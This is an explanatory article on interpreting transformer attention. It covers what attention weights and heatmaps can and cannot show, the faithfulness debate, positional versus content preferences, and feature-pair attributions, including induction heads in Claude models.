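# What high attention weights show about transformer heads and predictions

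## What an attention weight is and what people infer from it

Most present-day language models are transformers, a type of neural network that differs from older ones in its heavy use of attention. When a transformer computes a result for one place in a text, it assigns a weight to each place it can draw on and takes in information from those places in proportion to their weights. Anyone with access to the model can read these weights and colour the words of a sentence by them to make an attention heatmap. Many people have read such heatmaps as explanations, inferring that a word with a large weight is the reason the model answered as it did. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether that inference holds, which depends on what the weight multiplies and what happens to the product afterwards.

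### How an attention head works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translation. Most later language models use a simpler form that takes in a text from left to right and predicts the next piece. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector starts out as a learned representation of the token. Each layer of the network then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

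Every attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side. A head moves information between positions, and it does so with four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, the head computes from it a query, a key and a value (real models rescale xᵢ beforehand, a step these formulas leave out):

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

How much position i takes from position j depends on the query at i and the key at j. The head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each. The result is the attention score:

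sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

In the original transformer d was 64. The division is there for the sake of training. If the entries are independent with variance 1, their summed product has variance d, so longer vectors give wilder scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the next step almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores of one query into attention weights:

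aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one query add up to 1. In a left-to-right model, the query at position i gives zero weight to all later positions because the model sets their scores to minus infinity. Two properties of the softmax matter when reading a heatmap. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. And because the weights must add up to 1, a head assigns all its weight even when no position contains useful information.

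The head then uses the weights to add up the values, and the matrix W_O converts the sum into a vector that fits the residual stream:

hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V xⱼ)

The right-hand form splits the output into one vector per position, each scaled by its weight. It also separates the query-key computation, where W_Q and W_K determine where the weight goes, from the value-output computation, where W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from a position that receives weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. In a model that has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. A heatmap shows only the result of the query-key computation and contains no information about the value-output computation.

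The rest of the argument uses a made-up example. The text is "Paris is in", and the model should continue with "France". At the position of "in", one head produces a score of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "is" and 0 for "in" itself.

| Position | Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| 2 | is | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| 3 | in | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

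The exponentials sum to 23.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights, which don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. The exponential exaggerates differences between scores, so a score two points higher gets about 7.4 times the weight.

Each layer has many heads like this one, and they all add their outputs to the residual stream. A feed-forward layer then processes each position on its own, and the next attention layer works on the updated stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The encoder of the original transformer, the half that processes the source sentence, had six layers with eight heads each. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the feed-forward layers hold about two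 thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so attention is the smaller part of the model.

### Three claims about one weight

Someone who sees 0.84 on "Paris" may want to conclude any of three things from it, and people seldom keep them apart.

The most modest inference is a *routing claim*, the claim that a head sends much weight to a position because of a stated property. The weight can be read off directly, but attributing it to that property requires evidence. Suppose the claim is that this head picks out place names. "Paris" is a place name, but it is also the first token of the text, a capitalised word, and the token two places before the query. A head that responded to any one of these properties would produce the same 0.84. Distinguishing between them requires more texts, such as one in which the place name comes late or one that opens with a different word. The first position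 deserves particular suspicion because it is often an attention sink, a position that draws a large weight from many queries whatever its content.

A *contribution claim* is the stronger claim that the attended position appreciably changed the head's output. Attention weights alone cannot establish this, however many texts one collects, so supporting the claim also requires examining the value-output computation. "Paris" supplies 0.84 times its vector W_O W_V x₁, which is close to zero if that vector is. "Is" has a weight 7.4 times smaller, but it supplies the larger vector if W_O W_V x₂ is more than 7.4 times as long as W_O W_V x₁.

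The *explanation claim* is that the model's prediction depended on the attended position. Even if the head does pick out place names, and its output at "in" consists almost wholly of material from "Paris", the model might predict "France" just as confidently without this head. Another head may copy the same material. A later layer may erase what this head writes; Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear parts of the residual stream by writing in the negative of what is there. Or the head's output may have no bearing on the choice of this word. Testing the claim requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or to an internal quantity, made to see what else changes. For example, one could delete what the head takes from "Paris" and check whether the probability of "France" falls.

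If the probability does not fall, "Paris" may still matter a great deal through another head, so a small weight in one head is poor evidence that a word played no part. Also, after the first layer, the vector at a position doesn't necessarily represent only the word there. By the second layer, the vector at "is" may already hold information that an earlier head copied from "Paris". The 0.11 on "is" could then be, in effect, additional weight on "Paris", and a heatmap of the words would highlight the wrong one.

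Elhage and colleagues found a real case of this kind in very small transformers, with two layers and no feed-forward parts. Some second-layer heads, which they named induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If "Harry" appears again after an earlier "Harry Potter", an induction head puts its weight on the earlier "Potter" and makes "Potter" more likely as the next token. They report that this reading of the heatmap explains the model's behaviour for a fair number of tokens. But the induction head can find "Potter" only because a first-layer head has already copied to that position the information that the previous token is "Harry". The first-layer head's heatmap shows only weight on the preceding token, so a reader would have no reason to think it important. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the simple reading is right where heads act in isolation but can mislead where one head works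 on another's output. Full-sized models also have feed-forward parts, which can only add ways for the simple reading to mislead.

### How heatmaps became explanations

Attention is older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built it into a network that translated English into French. Earlier networks of this type compressed the source sentence into a single vector and did badly on long sentences. Theirs kept a vector for each source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for every word of the translation. The researchers plotted the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French along the other. For "European Economic Area", which has the opposite word order in French, the bright cells, marking high weights, correctly ran backwards through the English phrase.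 Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted these plots as showing which source positions were more important for each French word. They also noted that each word's vector contained information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the surrounding words, which complicates that interpretation. A second translation paper, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), printed similar grids next to reference alignments, the correct pairings of source and target words.

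In translation, a heatmap had a limited use and could be checked. Classification has no such check, because a film review comes with a positive or negative label but no answer key for which words should produce that label in a given network. Heatmaps spread to these tasks anyway, and people drew stronger conclusions from them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cite several publications that credit attention with making models interpretable, and state the underlying assumption that heavily weighted inputs are responsible for the output. In their example, the heatmap of a scathing review highlights "waste", and a reader could easily conclude that this word is largely why the model called the review negative. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe the implied explanation as a ranking in which people presume that an item with a higher weight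 mattered more to the output, although the heatmap shows only the weights.

Attention weights are appealing as explanations. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, point out that the weights link the input to the rest of the network and that training adjusts them for the task. Vaswani and colleagues, who invented the transformer, cautiously encouraged the idea. They listed as a side benefit that their design "could yield more interpretable models", and observed that many heads behaved in ways related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that attention heatmaps resemble the way people read, and that researchers rarely stated their assumption that a large weight means causal importance. They think heatmaps are good for generating hypotheses,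 which then have to be tested by intervention.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation", which covers two different properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction. Neither property guarantees the other. The heatmap highlighting "waste" is plausible whatever the network computed, because a person who disliked the film would have picked out the same word. As Serrano and Smith remark, an explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong.

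Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be the worst combination. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking heatmap would signal a correct answer, even though the heatmaps would not reflect how the model worked. So neither human approval nor improved human performance can establish that an explanation is faithful. A model's design cannot establish this either. Some researchers had described attention as "inherently interpretable", which Jacovi and Goldberg treat as a claim that needs testing like any other.

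Mohankumar, Nema and Narasimhan (2020) apply the two terms to attention in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*. The weights are a faithful explanation if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction, and a plausible one if they give a justification that a human can understand. In the recurrent networks they examined, much of the weight often fell on punctuation. This is evidence against plausibility but not, by itself, against faithfulness, since a network might really rely on punctuation.

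Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that because any explanation simplifies, every method will depart from what the model did on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They expect no method to be strictly faithful and would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, but they leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness, and without a measure it is hard to show that a method isn't faithful enough.

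### Recurrent networks and transformers

Most of the experiments that started the dispute in 2019 used recurrent networks, and none used transformers. They compared attention weights with other measures of importance and altered the weights to see whether predictions changed. A recurrent network processes tokens in order and at each step combines the new token with a summary of what came before. Jain and Wallace mainly ran one over the text in both directions to get a vector for each word, then applied attention once and passed the weighted sum to a final layer that made the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used the same design for their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Some of Serrano and Smith's models had two attention layers, of which they tested only the last. Some replaced the recurrent part with one that combines only neighbouring words, or left it out.

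In a network with a single attention layer, each word has one weight, and everything that reaches the final layer has passed through the weighted sum. Claiming that a word contributed to a prediction is then close to claiming that it explains the prediction. A transformer has a weight for every pair of positions in every head of every layer, and its residual stream carries information past the attention layers, so no single heatmap shows the model's attention. BERT, a transformer of modest size that Google released in 2018, has 144 heads. Jain and Wallace suspected that their recurrent networks gave poor heatmaps because each word's vector had already absorbed information from the other words before attention was applied. The same is true of a transformer from its second layer on, so their warning applies to transformers too. New experiments are needed to tell whether their measurements also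 hold, and three years into the debate, Bibal and colleagues could name only a few studies that examined attention as explanation in models with many heads.

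## Whether a high weight reflects position or content

The head may give "Paris" a weight of 0.84 because it picks out place names or because it favours the first position. To distinguish these explanations, one has to know how position affects an attention score, and then change position and content one at a time.

### What it means for a head to prefer something

A head has a preference if, across inputs and for a given kind of query, it produces higher scores at positions that have some property than at positions that lack it. One high weight is only a single instance, and it is usually consistent with several preferences.

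Four possible explanations of a high weight lead to different predictions about new texts. If the weight depends on *absolute position*, it falls on the first position in the text, or the fifth, whatever word is there. If it depends on *relative distance*, it falls on the word two positions before the query, for example, however long the text is. If it depends on the *token*, it falls on "Paris" wherever that word occurs. If it depends on a *kind of content*, such as place names, it also falls on "Rome" and "Nairobi", but perhaps not on "Paris" when that means the Trojan prince. The weight can also depend on a mixture of these, such as when it falls on the most recent place name. Because every score depends on the query as well as the key, a pattern that appears when the query is at "in" may be absent when it is at "is".

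### Why one weight means little without the others

The softmax makes every weight a comparison. Dividing one weight by another cancels the sum they share and leaves

aᵢⱼ / aᵢₖ = exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ)

which is why adding the same amount to every score changes no weight. A weight of 0.84 therefore doesn't show that the query and the key match well in any absolute sense, only that the other positions scored lower.

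The attention heads in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every key. For any one query, this bias adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the attention weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call it "completely meaningless" in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*.

A weight can also change a great deal while its own score stays the same. Removing the first position from the example, with the other two scores unchanged, raises the weight on "is" from 0.11 to 0.73, since exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.73, and the weight on "in" from 0.04 to 0.27. The ratio between the two weights stays at about 2.7.

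The length of the text matters for the same reason. If two other positions have equal scores, a position needs a score about 2.4 higher than theirs to get a weight of 0.84. If 999 other positions have equal scores, it needs a score about 8.6 higher. A weight of 0.04 is small in a text of three tokens, but in a text of a thousand it is 40 times what each token would get if the weights were equal. When comparing a head's behaviour across texts, it is therefore better to compare score differences, or ratios of weights, before comparing the weights.

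### How position enters the score

If the query and key depended only on the words, a head would give two occurrences of the same word the same score regardless of their positions. Transformers encode position in several ways, and each produces different patterns in a heatmap.

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text, called a position embedding, and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. Anything a head computes from the sum can therefore depend on the token's position as well as its content. ALiBi, a simpler scheme, subtracts m(i − j), a penalty proportional to the distance between query and key, directly from the attention score. With m = 0.5, a key ten tokens away has its score reduced by 5, so it gets about 1/150 of the weight of a key at the query's own position that had the same score before the penalty.

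Many newer models use rotary embeddings. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to its position. For a single pair that turns by θ per token, the product of query and key becomes

|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

where φ is the angle between the arrows before turning. The absolute positions drop out, and only the distance i − j remains. The turning rate determines how much distance matters. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, give about 1/10,000 of a radian per token as a typical slow rate. At that rate, two arrows that start out aligned still have 99.5% of their product at a distance of 1,000 tokens. If a pair turned by a whole radian per token, the product would change sign within two tokens.

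*LLM Biases* (2026) shows that a rotary score is, in general, a sum of cosines whose heights and offsets depend on the words, and that the resulting bias need not favour either recent or early positions. Wu and colleagues derive a gentle decay with distance, but they assume that a head uses only slowly rotating pairs of dimensions and that its queries and keys start out almost aligned. A head can also peak at some fixed distance, which gives a heatmap a diagonal stripe; *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies such stripes in rotary models. Because content and distance multiply in a rotary score, the score generally can't be split into a part due to position and a part due to content.

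The causal mask, which gives later positions zero weight, also causes positional effects, even in a model with no position encoding. As Lee (2025) describes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, every later token can draw on the first token, but the first token can draw only on itself. Adding up the weight each position receives can therefore be misleading. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head with no preference, which spreads its weight equally over the visible positions, gives the first position a total of about 7.5 across all queries and the last position 0.001. The mask hides nothing from the last query, though, so it cannot directly explain uneven weights in that query's row.

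The mask can also reintroduce absolute position into a rotary model. Suppose every text opens with the same special marker, and an early head spreads its weight equally over the positions it can see. At position i the marker gets 1/i of the weight, so the head's output carries information about i, which later heads can use. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) separates this effect from position information already in the residual stream by removing the mask from a trained model, so that every query draws on the same number of positions, and attributing any remaining absolute-position information to the residual stream. The paper acknowledges that this separation is approximate, because removing the mask also changes the vectors the network computes.

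### Position and token in GPT-2's first layer

In the first layer of GPT-2, the effects of position and content can almost be separated, which is hard to do in rotary models. The vector entering a head is (eⱼ + pⱼ) / σⱼ, the token's embedding plus the position's embedding, divided by a number that standardises the sum's size. Kamoda and colleagues substituted this expression into the formula for the attention score and expanded it into six terms, which they could compute from the model's parameters without running the model on any text. They measured each term's effect by removing it from the scores and seeing how much the attention weights changed.

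| Query's part | Attended position's part | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | Large; high for related or identical tokens |
| Position | Position | Large; wavy, and higher for nearby positions |
| Position | Token | Smaller |
| Token | Position | Smaller |
| None | Token | Large; in several heads, higher for rarer tokens |
| None | Position | Large; rises along the text |

The token-token term is high for word fragments that belong together. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". When the researchers ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by this term in head 7, with "iens" as the current token, "sap" and "Al" (as in "Aliens") ranked highest. The two purely positional terms add up to a bias towards recent tokens. The mask removes everything after the query, so a term that rises along the text has its highest visible value next to the query.

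Kamoda and colleagues then compared the positional terms with the attention weights on real text, for queries at position 500. In head 7, the positional terms alone predicted the pattern well, with most weight on the nearest tokens. They failed to predict the pattern in head 1, which put most of its weight on the query's own position. The decomposition suggests that this weight comes from content, although on a heatmap it looks like a positional preference. Head 1's token-token term is highest when the two tokens are identical, as they always are when a token attends to itself.

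This evidence for a routing claim is about as direct as it can be, because it comes from the arithmetic of the score, but it covers only one layer of one small model. The terms aren't perfectly separate, because the standardising number σⱼ depends on token and position together, although Kamoda and colleagues found little overlap between the two kinds of embedding. After the first layer, heads have already mixed information from several positions into every vector. Two of the six terms also depend on a query bias, which newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 leave out.

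### How recency develops during training

A preference for recent tokens in GPT-2 must come from training, because its position embeddings start out random. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) tracked how this preference develops in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*. They trained models of GPT-2's design and gave them a list of 500 common tokens in random order, followed by an exact copy of the list. For each token in the second copy, they recorded the attention scores on the first copy and arranged them by lag, the number of places after the token's earlier occurrence. They averaged the scores over ten random orders to reduce the influence of particular words.

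Most heads in the trained models showed some dependence on lag. On the smallest training set, a collection of Wikipedia articles, heads near the input favoured recent or early tokens. Many heads near the output combined a tilt towards recent tokens with a peak one place after the earlier occurrence, which is characteristic of the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described. In heads with this peak, the average tilt grew from 0 before training to about 0.003 per token after 3,000 training steps. The tilt is measured in scores rather than weights. If the scores enter the softmax unchanged, a tilt of 0.003 per token adds up to 1.2 points over 400 tokens, enough to multiply a weight by more than three.

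Mistry and colleagues also trained the small model with its position embeddings scaled to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times their normal size. The average tilt was 0 without position embeddings and between 0.0029 and 0.0053 with them, and it was steepest at double size. This suggests that the embeddings produce the preference for recent tokens, although a few other heads showed a weak tilt even without them, which the researchers think may come from the mask. All five models predicted text about equally well, so good predictions did not require a pronounced tilt. On larger training sets, the curves were too irregular to fit a tilt.

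Shuffling the list deals with the tilt better than with the peak, because the list always has 500 tokens and the position after a token's earlier occurrence is therefore always 499 tokens back. A head that favoured that distance would produce the same peak as an induction head. That would be a strange preference to learn from ordinary text, but ruling it out would require lists of different lengths.

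### How position bias builds up over layers

These measurements concern single heads, whereas most recent theory about position bias concerns the cumulative effect of many layers, which can be quite different. In a model with three positions where every head spreads its weight equally over the current and earlier positions, each position supplies a third of the last position's vector after one layer. By then, half of the second position's vector also comes from the first, so the first position's share grows in the next layer. After two layers, the first position accounts for 0.61 of the last position's vector, the second for 0.28 and the third for 0.11. After three layers the first accounts for 0.79, even though no head gives it more weight than the other positions it attends to.

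Wu and colleagues proved that, in general, the cumulative share of the first token approaches 1 as more attention layers with a causal mask are added, provided the parameters stay within bounds. Encodings that favour recent tokens work against this drift. With an ALiBi-style penalty of m per token, the token with the largest cumulative share after t layers is roughly t / (exp(m) − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens for ten layers and 285 for thirty. The nearest tokens still tend to get the most weight within each layer, so every heatmap can show most weight on recent words while the network as a whole draws mainly on earlier ones.

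Real models don't collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left the reason as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the residual stream, which the theorem leaves out. Because layers only add to that stream, part of each position's vector is carried forward without mixing with other positions. If each layer in the three-position example keeps half of the old vector, the shares after two layers are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. These form a shallow U, with the first and last positions higher than the middle one.

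To test the idea, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how much of each layer's output came from attention in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. From this they predicted the average influence of each position on the next token, and compared the prediction with how sensitive the model's output was to small changes in each input vector. They defined the error as the average distance the influence would have to shift to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of models and text collections, the error averaged 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for theirs. For the models with ALiBi, they ignored content and computed the attention weights from only the mask and the distance penalty, and the prediction still fitted well. They couldn't do this for rotary models, because setting the content part of the scores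 to zero also removes the positional part.

The bias seems to exist before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2, with or without rotary embeddings. A U-shaped average is therefore weak evidence that a trained model has learned to favour the ends of a text. The paper explains averages over many texts, but it doesn't explain why one head put a weight of 0.84 on one word.

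### Wrong answers in the middle and low weights in the middle

Much of this theory tries to explain a result from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), which reported that language models found information less reliably in the middle of a long input than near either end. The study tested an earlier generation of models and measured the accuracy of their answers, not their attention weights. A model could answer wrongly even if a head put a large weight on the right passage, because later layers might make poor use of what the head copied, and it could answer correctly even if the weight was small.

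Linking position bias in attention weights to errors in a model's answers takes separate evidence. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) examined attention weights while a model retrieved one entry from a list of 50 key-value pairs. The weights fell off with position in a pattern resembling that of the errors, and the paper concludes that the pattern of weights largely causes the bias in answers. The resemblance alone would not establish this. Herasimchyk and colleagues are more cautious and leave the link between their influence profile and retrieval errors to future work.

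A U-shaped accuracy curve can also arise in more than one way. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of an item in a list of eight. They then tested the networks on lists in which two positions held identical items and only the position of the correct label differed, so any gap in accuracy was due to position. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly. But the U appeared only in networks with position encodings, and only when the training data put the right answers at the beginning and end of the list. This need not contradict Chowdhury's finding of a U before training, because Chowdhury measured influence, while Wu and colleagues measured correct answers.

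### Keeping positions and moving content

Two tests can help show what a particular head responds to. The first changes the content at a fixed position, for example by replacing "Paris is in" with "Bread is in". The second moves the same content to a new position, as in "We know Paris is in", where "Paris" is the third word. Each result is ambiguous alone, but together they narrow the explanation.

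| New content at the old position | Old content at a new position | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weight stays high | Weight doesn't follow the content | A preference for the position |
| Weight falls | Weight follows the content | A preference for the content |
| Weight falls | Weight doesn't follow the content | A preference for that content at that position, or a response to the surrounding words |
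| Weight stays high | Some weight follows the content | Either property raises the score, or the head has no clear preference |

Moving the word in two different ways separates a preference for absolute position from one for relative position. "We know Paris is in" changes the absolute position of "Paris" but leaves it two places before the query. "Paris, they say, is in" keeps "Paris" first but changes its distance from the query. Replacing "Paris" with other words separates a preference for one token from a preference for a kind of content. If the weight stays high on "Rome" and falls on "Bread", the head isn't tied to the word "Paris".

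Adding words also lowers the weights on the existing words. If the added words "We" and "know" each score 1, the weight on "Paris" drops from 0.84 to 0.69, although its score is still 3. The ratio of the weights on "Paris" and "is" stays at 7.4, so the test should use ratios or scores.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formalize the test in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts *positionally* on an input if rearranging the vectors it can attend to leaves the score at each position unchanged, and *symbolically* if each score moves with its vector. They prove that a head can do both only if all these scores are equal, because the scores then depend on neither position nor content. The theorem also covers heads that come close to doing both, whose scores must vary little. This explains the last row of the table when the weights are almost even.

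They applied the idea to a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours and then asked for one person's colour. The researchers divided the input into blocks, swapped two blocks at a time, and compared the average weights before and after. If the two positions had weights of 0.08 and 0.02 and kept them after the swap, the head got a positional score of 1 for that pair. If the weights moved with the text, it got a symbolic score of 1. In either case the other score was 0.47 rather than zero, because the measure compares the directions of two pairs of positive numbers. A middling score therefore doesn't indicate a mixed preference.

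Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Slowly turning rotary pairs acted symbolically and faster ones positionally, as expected from the cosine formula, while the very fastest often scored high on both and produced nearly even weights. The scores also depended on the question. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the prompt asked about someone in the first block, and gradually gave way to positional behaviour as the question moved towards the last block. A label such as "positional head" therefore describes how a head behaves on a range of inputs, and a claim that uses the label should state that range.

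The formal test can mislead in two ways. First, if every position has the same key, swapping them changes nothing, so any head looks positional. Text full of repeated or very similar words is therefore a poor choice for the test. Second, the definitions involve moving whole vectors, which in GPT-2 include the position embeddings. Every head in GPT-2 therefore counts as symbolic, even one whose weights depend only on how recent a token is. For such a model, one has to move the words and leave the position embeddings in place. Rotary models have a milder form of this problem in later layers, where a vector may contain information about its original position that was added by earlier heads. Moving the words and rerunning the whole model avoids this, but it also changes the vectors at other positions, which may be what shifts the weight.

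## Which features make a head attend

Swapping and moving words can show that a head's weight follows content rather than position. But the vector at "Paris" holds many kinds of content, such as that the token is a city, is French and has a capital letter, and these tests don't show which of them the head responds to. To find out, researchers split the vectors into features, directions that each stand for one identifiable property, and calculate what each feature adds to the score.

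### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. They then label each direction by looking at the texts in which it is active. The residual stream at position i becomes

xᵢ = Σₘ zᵢₘ fₘ + b + rᵢ

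where fₘ is the direction of feature m, zᵢₘ is how strongly that feature is active at position i, b is a constant vector, and rᵢ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The attention score is a product of two such sums, so it multiplies out like a pair of brackets, with every feature at the query position meeting every feature at the attended position:

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ zᵢₘ zⱼₙ (W_Q fₘ · W_K fₙ) / √d + terms containing b or r

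Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the terms of this sum query-key (QK) attributions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already written attention scores as sums over pairs of dictionary features. Kamoda and colleagues expanded GPT-2's first-layer scores in a similar way, using token and position embeddings instead of learned features. Learned features make this possible in later layers, where a vector is no longer just the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding.

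In the made-up example, the query at "in" has one active feature, "location phrase", with strength 2. At "Paris", two features are active: "city" with strength 1.5 and "first token" with strength 1.

| From the query position | From "Paris" | Calculation | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location phrase | City | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Location phrase | First token | 2 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Constant part | First token | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 |

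The last factor in each calculation comes from the head's matrices. The terms add up to 3, the score that gave "Paris" its weight of 0.84. In this head, most of the score comes from "Paris" being a city and a fifth from its being the first token, a breakdown the heatmap cannot show.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so it is often more useful to break down the difference between the scores at two positions, as *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* also did. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but they still have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere. Rotary embeddings complicate the breakdown because they add positional information that no feature of the residual stream contains. The layer's rescaling step also has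 to be approximated, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes when it writes out the same sum. If the leftover rᵢ is large, the biggest terms may have no label.

### What the head writes

The same substitution works for the value-output computation. A feature n at position j adds

aᵢⱼ zⱼₙ W_O W_V fₙ

to the head's output at position i. To interpret this vector, one multiplies it by the direction of a feature that may be active after the head has run. If a "French city" feature at "Paris" turns into a "say France" feature at "in", the product is large. This value-output attribution contains the attention weight as a plain multiplier, so it takes the routing as given and describes what the head does with it.

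The query affects how much a head copies from a position, but not what it copies. Elhage and colleagues found in a one-layer model that if a single head makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because it copies the same information from "keep" in both cases. So even when we fully understand why a head attends to a word, some of its effects may still look like mistakes.

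### An induction head that matches rhymes

Induction heads are the easiest case for this method. In the "Harry Potter" example, the attention score on "Potter" is high because the query feature "current token is Harry" interacts with the key feature "previous token was Harry". Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of language couldn't help. The heads still attended to the right places.

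Larger models also have induction heads that match tokens more loosely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's attention weights over a large body of text and computing its attributions, and applies it to four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The tool gives every head an induction score, which is its average attention weight on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. High-scoring heads in early layers often copy literally, while some in the middle layers match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

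One of these heads attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". This could not be literal induction, because "gleam" had not appeared earlier in the text. The head matched by sound instead: the top query-key attribution paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as any induction head would, with the top output attribution pairing "current token is a line break" with "say a line break".

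The head's query is at "gleam", so its output affects the prediction of what comes after that word, and it copied the end of the line. Someone looking at a heatmap might misread this in two ways, either by noticing the rhyme and concluding that the head helped the model choose "gleam", or by seeing only a high weight on a line break and dismissing it as a habit of attending to punctuation. Automatic searches can miss such heads too, because the induction score counts only literal matches. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now ranks heads by this score, among others, and covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

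A single high weight can also have several causes at once. Kamath and colleagues gave the same Claude model an earlier test text, "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", and it continued with "Sue". In the attributions, a "Mary" feature interacted with a "token after Mary" feature, as in literal induction. Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles interacted with itself. Pairings across these two groups contributed little. The constant part of the query also interacted with general name features, so the heads tended to attend to names whatever the query was. Describing such heads as continuing repeated sequences would therefore be accurate but incomplete.

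### One head with three behaviours

Anthropic's researchers first found another of the four heads while studying how the model breaks lines at a fixed width. At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break and, together with heads in the previous layer, computes the length of the line. The head appears specialized for this task on texts chosen to study it.

On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that the head also attends from the second token of a year to the first, and from the end of a long word to its beginning, for instance from "ability" to "interpret". Claude's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776". These two patterns and the line breaks account for most of the examples they looked at.

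Three patterns on a heatmap could still be one behaviour if tokens that look different produce similar queries and keys. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs on which its output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. The researchers use this method to generate hypotheses, since the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect the score. They think a more direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for this head.

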